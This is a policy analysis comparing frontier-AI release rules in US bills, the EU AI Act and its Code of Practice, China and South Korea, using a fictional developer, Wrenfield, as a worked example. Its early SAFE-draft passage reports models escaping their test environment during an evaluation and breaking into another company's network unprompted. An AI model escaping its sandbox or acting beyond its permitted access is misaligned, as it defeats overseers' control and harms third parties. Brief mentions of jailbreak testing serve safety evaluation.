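*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the newest bills: the SAFE AI Act draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. All three go further than earlier bills and would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require approval before any release of an advanced model, making it the first of these proposals to amount to a full licensing requirement.

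The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards, both before internal use and before release. The senators' August letter describes a July incident in which OpenAI models, during an internal evaluation, escaped their testing environment and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. A test required only before release would have come too late to prevent that break-in.

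SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Senator Schiff prefers independent monitors to government ones. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he called monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions.

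### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order, step by step

The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government the most detailed power to stop a model of any bill so far. It began as part of a 269-page draft that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released on June 4, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). After comments from researchers and advocacy groups, the sponsors cut it to a narrower bill on frontier models. It was introduced as H.R. 9925 on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

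The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), works much like California's law for an ordinary release. The developer publishes a report on the model before or at release and does not have to give the government an early copy. But Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the size of the developer.

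The bill's trigger is an "imminent" catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is years away. A Secretary could argue that any model with a material chance of one day helping a terrorist carries a present risk. A court would probably require more, since otherwise "imminent" would add almost nothing.

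**The provisional order.** Suppose Wrenfield launches its model, and a month later a university's larger trial finds that the model doubles novices' success at planning to grow a dangerous microbe. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before any technical assessment. The Secretary must first give Wrenfield notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the risk leaves no time for them. The order binds as soon as Wrenfield receives it. The Secretary need not shut down the whole model and could instead bar only users whom Wrenfield has not vetted, or suspend access until a particular filter works.

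Wrenfield then has 10 days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and rule. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must let Wrenfield see the information behind it. However, the judge at this hearing is the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks. The provisional order ends after 45 days or 7 days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. If Wrenfield asks for a hearing on day 2 and the ruling comes on day 32, the order ends on day 39 unless a final order has already replaced it. The Secretary cannot then issue another provisional order on the same facts.

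A final order requires a full written finding with its factual basis. If the department has published relevant testing methods, it must apply them and attach the result. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for another 90 days any number of times, with a new finding each time. Wrenfield can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift it once Wrenfield meets its conditions or the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk.

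**Court review.** Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. Wrenfield could therefore lose 45 days of sales with no hearing outside the department. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, ordinary judicial review would never become available. ARI's proposal allows only 72 hours without court involvement.

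A challenge to a final order goes to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it. The judge can set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this deferential test, the judge asks whether the Secretary reasoned sensibly from the evidence. A Secretary who relied on a careful university trial would probably win even if other scientists disputed it. The losing side has 30 days to appeal.

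The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A person who willfully violates an order faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so Wrenfield could not avoid it by releasing the same model under another name. Congress would receive a copy of any order within three days, but the Secretary would have to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

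Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an action taken any other way. The sponsors almost certainly had the June episode in mind when they wrote this clause, but it might not have prevented that episode. The clause depends on the government's stated ground, and a department that cites a "national security concern" can say it was worried about something short of catastrophe. Wrenfield's lawyers would then have to prove that the officials were in fact acting on a fear of imminent catastrophe.

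### Stopping a model or approving it

The July FRONTIER Act could stop a dangerous model, but it does not require approval before release. The government bears the burden of proof at launch. The Secretary's power covers development and internal use, so the Secretary could restrict a model before anyone outside the company uses it, but would first have to learn of the danger.

The bill requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. For the very largest developers, a licensed independent verification organization, a private body that assesses their safety practices, must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A company of Wrenfield's size might have no such assessor. The Secretary would learn of its inconclusive trial from the public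 report on launch day, and five plans against two would be weak support for even a preliminary determination. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, objects that "we can see a lot, but still only act on large events".

An emergency power suits a model that runs on its developer's own computers. Anthropic's June shutdown took hours, which suggests that a company can withdraw such a model quickly when ordered to. Withdrawal would not undo harm already done, but most releases would be harmless, and their users would not have to wait months for an agency's approval. The government would also need fewer experts, since it would investigate a few alarms instead of every launch.

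The case for prior approval is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights. Strangers can copy the weights within minutes, and an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. By the time the Secretary signed the order, it would reach very few of the copies. The July text treats publishing the weights as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report from the developer but still no approval.

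To approve models before release, the regulator must have enough skilled testers and be able to define a safe model. Without that definition, a developer's launch depends on an official's discretion. Slow implementation is also a danger. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE draft's emergency halting power would begin almost immediately but that most of its measures would take 18 months, a very long time at the current pace of AI progress.

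Money and staff are a problem for the emergency power too. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The July bill assigns its rulemaking and licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It mentions that post only in its list of definitions and appropriates nothing for the office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes this gap. An understaffed department would probably either miss real dangers or rely on whichever outside experts contacted it.

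None of these bills looked close to passage in early December. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that sources considered the Senate negotiators' bill the only viable option before 2027. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators' talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

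SAFE has one Republican sponsor, Maloy. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues call that act the least prescriptive of the three newest bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Any bill not enacted by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Democratic-controlled Congress.

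## What do the European Union, China and South Korea require before release?

Of the three, only China requires officials to clear a public AI service before release. The officials mostly test the service's answers, including those about politics. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. It can have a model taken off the market, but developers do not need its approval to release one. From December 2027, the EU will also require companies that make AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, to show before sale that their products meet legal requirements, though most will do the checking themselves. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to manage risks, with a maximum fine of about $20,000.

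### The EU's two tracks

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems separately from the models inside them. Its strictest rules for systems that companies may lawfully sell apply to those it calls high-risk, a label that depends on what the system is for. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models and any others that could do harm on a similar scale.

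The Act presumes that a model belongs in this last group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the European threshold covers about six times as many models as the American one. These counts are outsiders' estimates and probably omit recent models whose developers published no training figures.

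One product can involve both tracks. Suppose a software company builds a program that ranks job applicants, using the model from Wrenfield, the fictional developer whose weapons test was inconclusive. Wrenfield is responsible for the model, and the software company has to show that the ranking program meets the rules for hiring.

### High-risk systems and who checks them

The Act's Annex III lists eight areas in which AI systems can be high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. A system is also high-risk if it is a product that EU product law already requires an outside body to inspect, such as many medical devices, or if it helps keep such a product safe. When the Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications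 would be high-risk.

Even in the eight areas, a provider (the company that puts the system on the market) can conclude that its system poses no significant risk of harm. It must then write down its reasons before sale, show them to authorities on request, and register the system, but it can skip the remaining requirements.

The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its training data, write detailed technical documentation and build in automatic logging. The system must come with usable instructions, allow people to oversee it, and be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The provider also needs a quality management system, which means written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. Before sale, the provider must show that it has met these requirements through a conformity assessment, which takes one of two forms.

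Under **internal control**, the provider assesses itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system follows the Act. It examines its own documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking also found on toys and kettles, and in most cases registers the system in an EU database.

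The CE marking on a hiring program will therefore mean only that its maker has declared it compliant. If the marking or the declaration is missing or wrong, the national authority sets a deadline for correcting it and can then prohibit or recall the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 83*. Authorities can also investigate whether the system meets the requirements, but they will usually do so after people have started using it.

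The stricter form involves a notified body, which is an organization, often a private company, that an EU state has designated to assess products. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it can have full access to the training and test data where it needs them. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It may examine the trained model, including its parameters, only if all other reasonable means have failed and it gives its reasons.

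If the system fails the assessment, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain why, and the provider may not sell the system. If it passes, the notified body still audits the provider periodically and may retest the system. An assessor with these powers could require a larger trial than Wrenfield's small one. But notified bodies assess high-risk systems, not general-purpose models.

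Few systems need assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor. The European Commission's *Article 43* puts seven of the eight Annex III areas under internal control, meaning that providers assess their own systems. These areas include systems that screen job applicants, grade students or score borrowers. A provider can need a notified body only for biometric systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd or infer emotions. If the provider has fully applied the EU's official technical standards, it can choose between internal control and a notified body. If it has not, or if the standards do not exist yet, it must use a notified body. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor acts as the notified body.

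Outside assessors also check AI in medical devices and similar products, but mainly because those products already required outside assessment. The Act adds its own requirements to the existing inspection. A July 2026 amendment confirms that including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to choose an outside assessment. Among the uses listed in Annex III, the Act creates a new outside check only for biometrics.

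The size of the possible harm doesn't easily justify this line. A hiring program that wrongly marks down older applicants can affect thousands of people who never learn why they were rejected, yet only its maker has to test it before sale. The limited capacity of outside assessors is probably part of the explanation. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, but Article 43 requires it to consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough capable notified bodies.

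A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, even if only its current customer will use the changed system. Systems that keep learning after sale are exempt for changes the provider described in its original documentation. The American rule for medical devices is similar, but the FDA must approve the plan for changes, whereas a European provider under internal control approves its own.

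### What the Digital Omnibus changed

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for Annex III systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start to December 2, 2027 for those systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reports that this amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026. The regulation says that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

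The delay could have effects long after 2027, because the Act exempts most systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that if a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units without any assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

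A maker of hiring software therefore has a good reason to sell its first copy by December 1, 2027. A significant change to a product ends the exemption, so it is worth less for software, which providers update often, than for a product such as a lift. The exemption may also make providers reluctant to improve old products significantly.

The Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk category. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. AI in machinery moves from the Act's main rules to machinery law, where the Commission must add matching requirements that apply by August 2028.

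Another amendment makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for some outside assessments before sale. These are assessments of high-risk systems that a company builds on its own model or that are part of a very large online platform. The AI Office must delegate the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays. This will seldom apply, since so few systems need an outside assessment, but it might if Wrenfield sold a chatbot that read customers' emotions from their faces.

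One new rule already works as a safety requirement for release. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited companies from marketing AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers general image generators if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes, and if the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against it. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide yearly turnover for violations.

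No official approves the safeguards in advance, but launching without them is illegal. New York's repealed ban on unreasonably risky models would have worked much the same way for weapons and mass casualties. The European ban is easier to apply because anyone can see whether an image generator produces a forbidden picture, while a model's help with weapons is hard to measure.

### The duties of frontier developers

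The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission. Article 55 of the Act adds four duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the first two, which are to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The other two are to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft and tampering. CSIS notes that the Act does not require anyone outside the company to do the evaluation.

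The duties can begin before a public launch. The Act exempts some models that a company uses only for internal processes, but according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. If Wrenfield's researchers have been using the new model since summer, the European rules may already cover it.

Article 55 does not define how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) answer both questions in the safety and security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025, while xAI signed only that chapter and Meta refused to sign. A developer that has not signed the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, as activeMind.legal's *Article 55*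 sets out. Signing settles what the AI Office will expect to see, but it does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act.

### The Code's rule for going ahead

The Code comes closer than any American law on frontier models to requiring a developer to show that a model is safe enough. Before release, a company that has signed it must:

1. identify the systemic risks its model could pose, always including a set that the Code specifies;
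2. define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and justify which level of risk it would accept;
3. test the model and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is;
4. add a safety margin, to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model's capabilities and safeguards that fail;
5. decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the company may not proceed until it has added safeguards and reassessed the risks. The rule covers development and internal use as well as release.

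The safety margin would matter most to Wrenfield. Wrenfield's own framework lets it launch despite its inconclusive trial. Under the Code, that doubt is a reason for a wider margin, and Wrenfield has to justify accepting the risk. It would probably need a larger trial or stronger safeguards to do that convincingly. However, Wrenfield's own staff would still be the first to judge whether the justification is good enough.

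The company must send the AI Office two main documents. The first is its safety framework, which the company must finalize at least two weeks before release and send within five business days of finalizing it. The AI Office should therefore have it about a week before release.

The second is the Model Report, in which the company explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It includes all test results that matter for understanding the risks, so Wrenfield would have to submit even the trial it might prefer to leave out. For each relevant test, the report also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs so that the AI Office can form its own view.

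But the report is due only by the time of release. If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead but need not include the full test results. So even if Wrenfield follows the Code exactly, the AI Office may not see the details of the trial until three weeks after customers get the model.

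The Code is stronger on changes after release, which many safety frameworks handle poorly. A company must update its report if a change materially undermines its earlier reasoning. The Code's examples include giving the model new tools or more computing power at the time of use. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. It must also normally send an updated report every six months for its most capable models.

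### When outsiders have to test the model

The Code also generally requires a company to have independent external evaluators assess its model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes two exceptions. A company can skip this external assessment if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Otherwise, the company must give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

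An early draft of the Code was stricter. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes its commitment to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. CSIS reports that industry thought even the final version went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

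The first exception sensibly spares a company from paying for the same test twice. But small differences can add up over a chain of comparisons, as they can under the FDA's 510(k) route. Any flaw in the first assessment also carries over to later models. To guard against this, the Code requires the company to explain the comparison in its Model Report. The company must also justify any use of the second exception there. Otherwise, it could start looking for evaluators a week before launch and say it had found none.

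Under the Code, external evaluators cannot veto a release. The company must give the AI Office any available reports from them and explain whether and how their views influenced its decision. Critical evaluators therefore have some influence, because the AI Office will read their criticism alongside the company's explanation.

Outside testing continues after release. Unless its model is exempt as comparably safe, a company must give enough independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules for responsible testing, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Although the public would already have the model, Wrenfield's university critics could use this access to run the larger trial that the company skipped.

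### What the Commission can do about a dangerous model

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, and it can use independent experts to do so, according to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk, according to its page on *Article 93*. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

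A developer that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to breaches of Article 55. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

These powers were four months old in early December 2026, and the EU's courts had not had time to rule on how serious a concern must be before the Commission can demand a recall. The Commission also has to learn of a danger before it can act. If a developer follows the Code, its Model Report should help, since it contains far more than the public summary California requires. But a model may be on the market for weeks before anyone at the AI Office reads its report closely.

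The Omnibus gave the AI Office separate powers over AI systems, including the best-known chatbots, that companies build on their own models. Its officials can order access to such a system and, in the EU, enter the company's premises and copy its records. A company that resists an inspection or ignores a corrective order can face daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover. Before it finds a violation, the AI Office must share its preliminary findings with the company.

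These powers will have little to do with conformity assessment until the requirements for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027. But the powers can already help enforce the Act's bans, including the new one on intimate images.

### China's filing system

China's filing system for generative AI services works much like a licence. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, a provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this covers nearly every chatbot open to the public in mainland China. Research and internal company use are exempt if the public has no access.

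The provider first assesses its own service or hires someone to do so. It then submits the results, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and information about its training data to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials try out the service and can ask for changes before the national office decides. A company that builds an app on an approved model usually needs only a simpler provincial registration.

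A 2024 technical document, TC260-003, turned the law's broad terms into pass marks, and the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 has followed its approach since November 2025. The document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group concerns "core socialist values" and includes inciting people to overthrow the state, damaging the country's image, terrorism and pornography. The other four cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

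| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions on the listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5 percent |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96 percent acceptable |

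The third test includes questions about China's political system, history and culture that a model should answer, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse every political question. The developer has to train the model to give answers that officials accept.

Whatever one thinks of the aims, the method has an advantage over Western rules because a developer knows before it starts what it must measure and what score it needs. California leaves both to the company, and the EU's Code lets the company decide what level of risk is acceptable.

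But a pass rate is a poor measure of catastrophic risk. A model that gave unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions would still pass. That may be tolerable if those answers are insults, but not if one is a workable plan for growing a pathogen. Wrenfield's trial would probably matter little, because none of the pass marks measures how much a model helps novices build weapons. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese authorities published in September 2025, discusses weapons knowledge and loss of control, but only as guidance, with no pass mark.

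The CAC had listed 302 filed services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. The lists show that the system can handle many products, but not how strict it is, because the CAC publishes only the services that passed. Providers that break the rules risk an order to correct the problem or suspend the service.

An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, added a general article on AI that calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision. *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (ifeng, 2026) reports that on November 3 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could extend checks beyond a service's answers to how a company develops and secures its models, but the announcement does not bind any developer.

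### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Like the EU's Act, it has separate rules for sensitive uses and for very large models. The sensitive uses, which the Korean act calls high-impact AI, include medical care, energy, transport, hiring and loans.

A company must review in advance whether its product counts as high-impact, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. If the product is high-impact, the company must manage the product's risks, provide for human oversight, explain the system's results as far as technically possible and keep records of its safety measures. The act only requires the company to try to obtain outside verification or certification beforehand, so a company can lawfully sell a high-impact system that no outsider has examined. But certification has a commercial benefit, because public bodies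 are to give priority to certified products when they buy.

For very large models, the government set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's, and added conditions on how advanced and risky the system is. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry.

Wrenfield would thus have to address its inconclusive trial in its risk assessment and tell the ministry what it had done, but it could launch without waiting for the ministry's opinion. If the ministry found a violation of the act, it could order Wrenfield to stop or correct it. The maximum fine for ignoring that order is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. A large foreign developer would worry far more about its reputation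 in Korea than about the fine.

### An international promise, and the rules side by side

Some governments and companies have also made promises about testing that no court can enforce. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Companies that signed can decide for themselves when testing is appropriate, so the Paris Call adds little for developers that already follow the EU's Code.

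The table compares the binding rules and also covers the Code that many developers use to comply with the EU's rules. Dates are as of December 5, 2026.

| Rules | What the company must show | Who judges | When | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems under internal control (from December 2, 2027) | The system meets the Act's requirements | The provider | Before sale, and again after a substantial modification | Prohibition or recall; up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
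| EU, high-risk systems that need a notified body (biometrics from December 2, 2027; products from August 2, 2028) | The same, with full documentation and tests | The notified body | Before sale, with periodic audits afterwards | No certificate and no lawful sale; the same fines |
| EU, models with systemic risk (duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026) | It has assessed and reduced systemic risks; under the Code, the remaining risk is acceptable | The developer first, often with external evaluators; the Commission can disagree later | Under the Code, framework about a week before release and reasons by release day | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
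| China, public generative AI services (since August 15, 2023) | The service passes content tests | The CAC | Before public launch | No lawful public service without filing; suspension |
| South Korea, very large models (since January 22, 2026) | It has identified, assessed and reduced risks | The developer, which reports to the ministry | Throughout the system's life, with no approval before release | Corrective order; up to 30 million won for ignoring it |

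## Can a developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it?

A developer cannot prove that a frontier model is safe in every use, because no set of tests covers everything that millions of people will ask it to do. It can gather good evidence for narrower claims, for instance that a new version deceives users no more often than the old one did on the same test. Whether the law should make developers produce such evidence is a separate question. The usual case for doing so rests on four premises:

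1. The harm from a bad release may be irreversible.
2. The developer knows more about the model than anyone else.
3. Liability comes too late, after the harm.
4. Developers can get adequate evidence of safety before release.

If all four conditions hold, a developer should have to show that a model's risk is acceptable before releasing it, and should not be allowed to release it if the evidence is inconclusive.

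### Objections to the argument

Release is most clearly irreversible when a developer publishes a model's weights. When OpenAI delayed a downloadable model for more safety tests in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. If the developer can switch a model off within hours, release is irreversible only if a short period of access is enough to do lasting damage.

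Holding a model back can also do irreversible harm, for example if a patient dies waiting for a treatment the model would have helped find. The economist Sam Peltzman raised this objection about medicines in 1973, estimating that the stricter proof Congress had required since 1962 more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year. One reply is that a developer can release a model in stages, so that the people with the most to gain get it early. OpenAI did something like this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which it released first to a limited set of organizations, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. Only a small group of trusted testers had access to the model's strongest cyber capabilities.

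The second premise, that developers know more about their models than outsiders do, is hard to dispute. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders rarely learn the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. It therefore seems fair to ask developers to produce the evidence they hold. But a developer can know more than anyone else and still not know enough to prove a model safe. In 2026, several developers were surprised by their own models.

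Producing evidence also costs money, which favors large companies. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI start-ups, argued in 2023 that the heads of big AI companies wanted regulation because it would protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by exempting small companies, as the state laws partly do, but a well-funded newcomer could then be exempt too.

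Liability also fails to address near misses, a weakness beyond those Shavell identified. If someone notices an attack in time to prevent damage, there is nothing to sue over, and no court examines what went wrong. The Record reported that the testing incidents of summer 2026 prompted policymakers to ask about liability and disclosure standards. Defenders of liability can reply that it avoids the delay that a duty to prove safety imposes on every model, including harmless ones.

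Delay is probably the objection with the most political weight. President Trump held back even a voluntary testing order in May 2026 over worries about American competitiveness. Actual delays so far have been short. OpenAI said on August 7 that it was slowing GPT-6 Astra's release for more tests, and it launched the model on September 3. An agency with a queue of applications could take much longer. But a rule that binds every developer removes the risk that a cautious one will lose ground to rivals. OpenAI faced that risk in August when it paused some of its work, days after Anthropic had insisted it had no need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

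The last objection is that releases, or customers, will move abroad. The senators who criticized the June 2026 export controls raised this objection about Chinese models. Moving its headquarters would not help a company much, because the EU's rules apply to any company that sells there and China approves public chatbots itself. Downloadable models are a harder problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in 2026 that leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If AISI is right, holding back a dangerous American model gives defenders months rather than years to repair their systems.

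None of these objections defeats the argument outright, but they support a burden of proof that grows with the model's danger and with how hard it would be to recall. The fourth premise is the weakest, and the rest of the argument depends on it. If no developer can prove that a model is safe, requiring that proof before release amounts to banning release.

### Capability tests, safeguard tests and safety cases

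Developers use two main kinds of test. A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get the most out of it, usually with its filters off. The trial at Wrenfield, the fictional developer, is a capability test with only 12 novices in each group.

Such trials need far more people than that. If the true success rates were the ones Wrenfield saw, 42 percent with the model and 17 percent without, a trial would need about 50 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 17 to 27 percent, it would need about 265 in each group. A company can therefore easily avoid finding an effect by running a trial that is too small.

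A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections hold when skilled people attack them. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and attacks by internal and external testers. The claim compares the model with an older one and covers the attacks those testers thought of. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many different requests) against the best-defended systems.

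A safety case combines the results into what AISI defines as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in a particular training or deployment context. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. AISI has published a template for an "inability" case, in which the developer argues that the model lacks a dangerous capability. It has also published an example of a safeguards case, in which the developer argues that protections would stop people from misusing a capability the model has.

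Wrenfield cannot honestly make an inability case, because its trial leaves open whether the model helps novices. It could try a safeguards case instead:

- The filters block nearly all requests for help with dangerous microbes.
- Staff detect and ban users who repeatedly try to get around the filters.
- Thieves cannot copy the model and remove the filters.
- Wrenfield can fix a new jailbreak before anyone uses it to do serious harm.

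Each claim in a safety case needs its own evidence, and the case fails if the model leaks, even if the filters are good. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can at least see which claim to challenge.

OpenAI made a similar switch in the summer of 2026, though not under that name. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after internal tests of GPT-6 Astra, the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI then treated the model as having those capabilities, in effect placing the burden of proof on itself. The inconclusive result did not prevent a release, but it led OpenAI to tighten its security and limit who could use the capabilities.

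### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a developer runs *n* trials, each of which fails independently with the same unknown probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If none occur, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5 percent.

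Taking the natural logarithm of both sides of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 300,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. If users make 10 million comparable requests a day, a failure rate at the bound means 100 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the trials cannot show that. The developer would need 30 million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure a day.

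How bad this is depends on the kind of failure, since a hundred attempted break-ins a day would matter far more than a hundred badly formatted spreadsheets.

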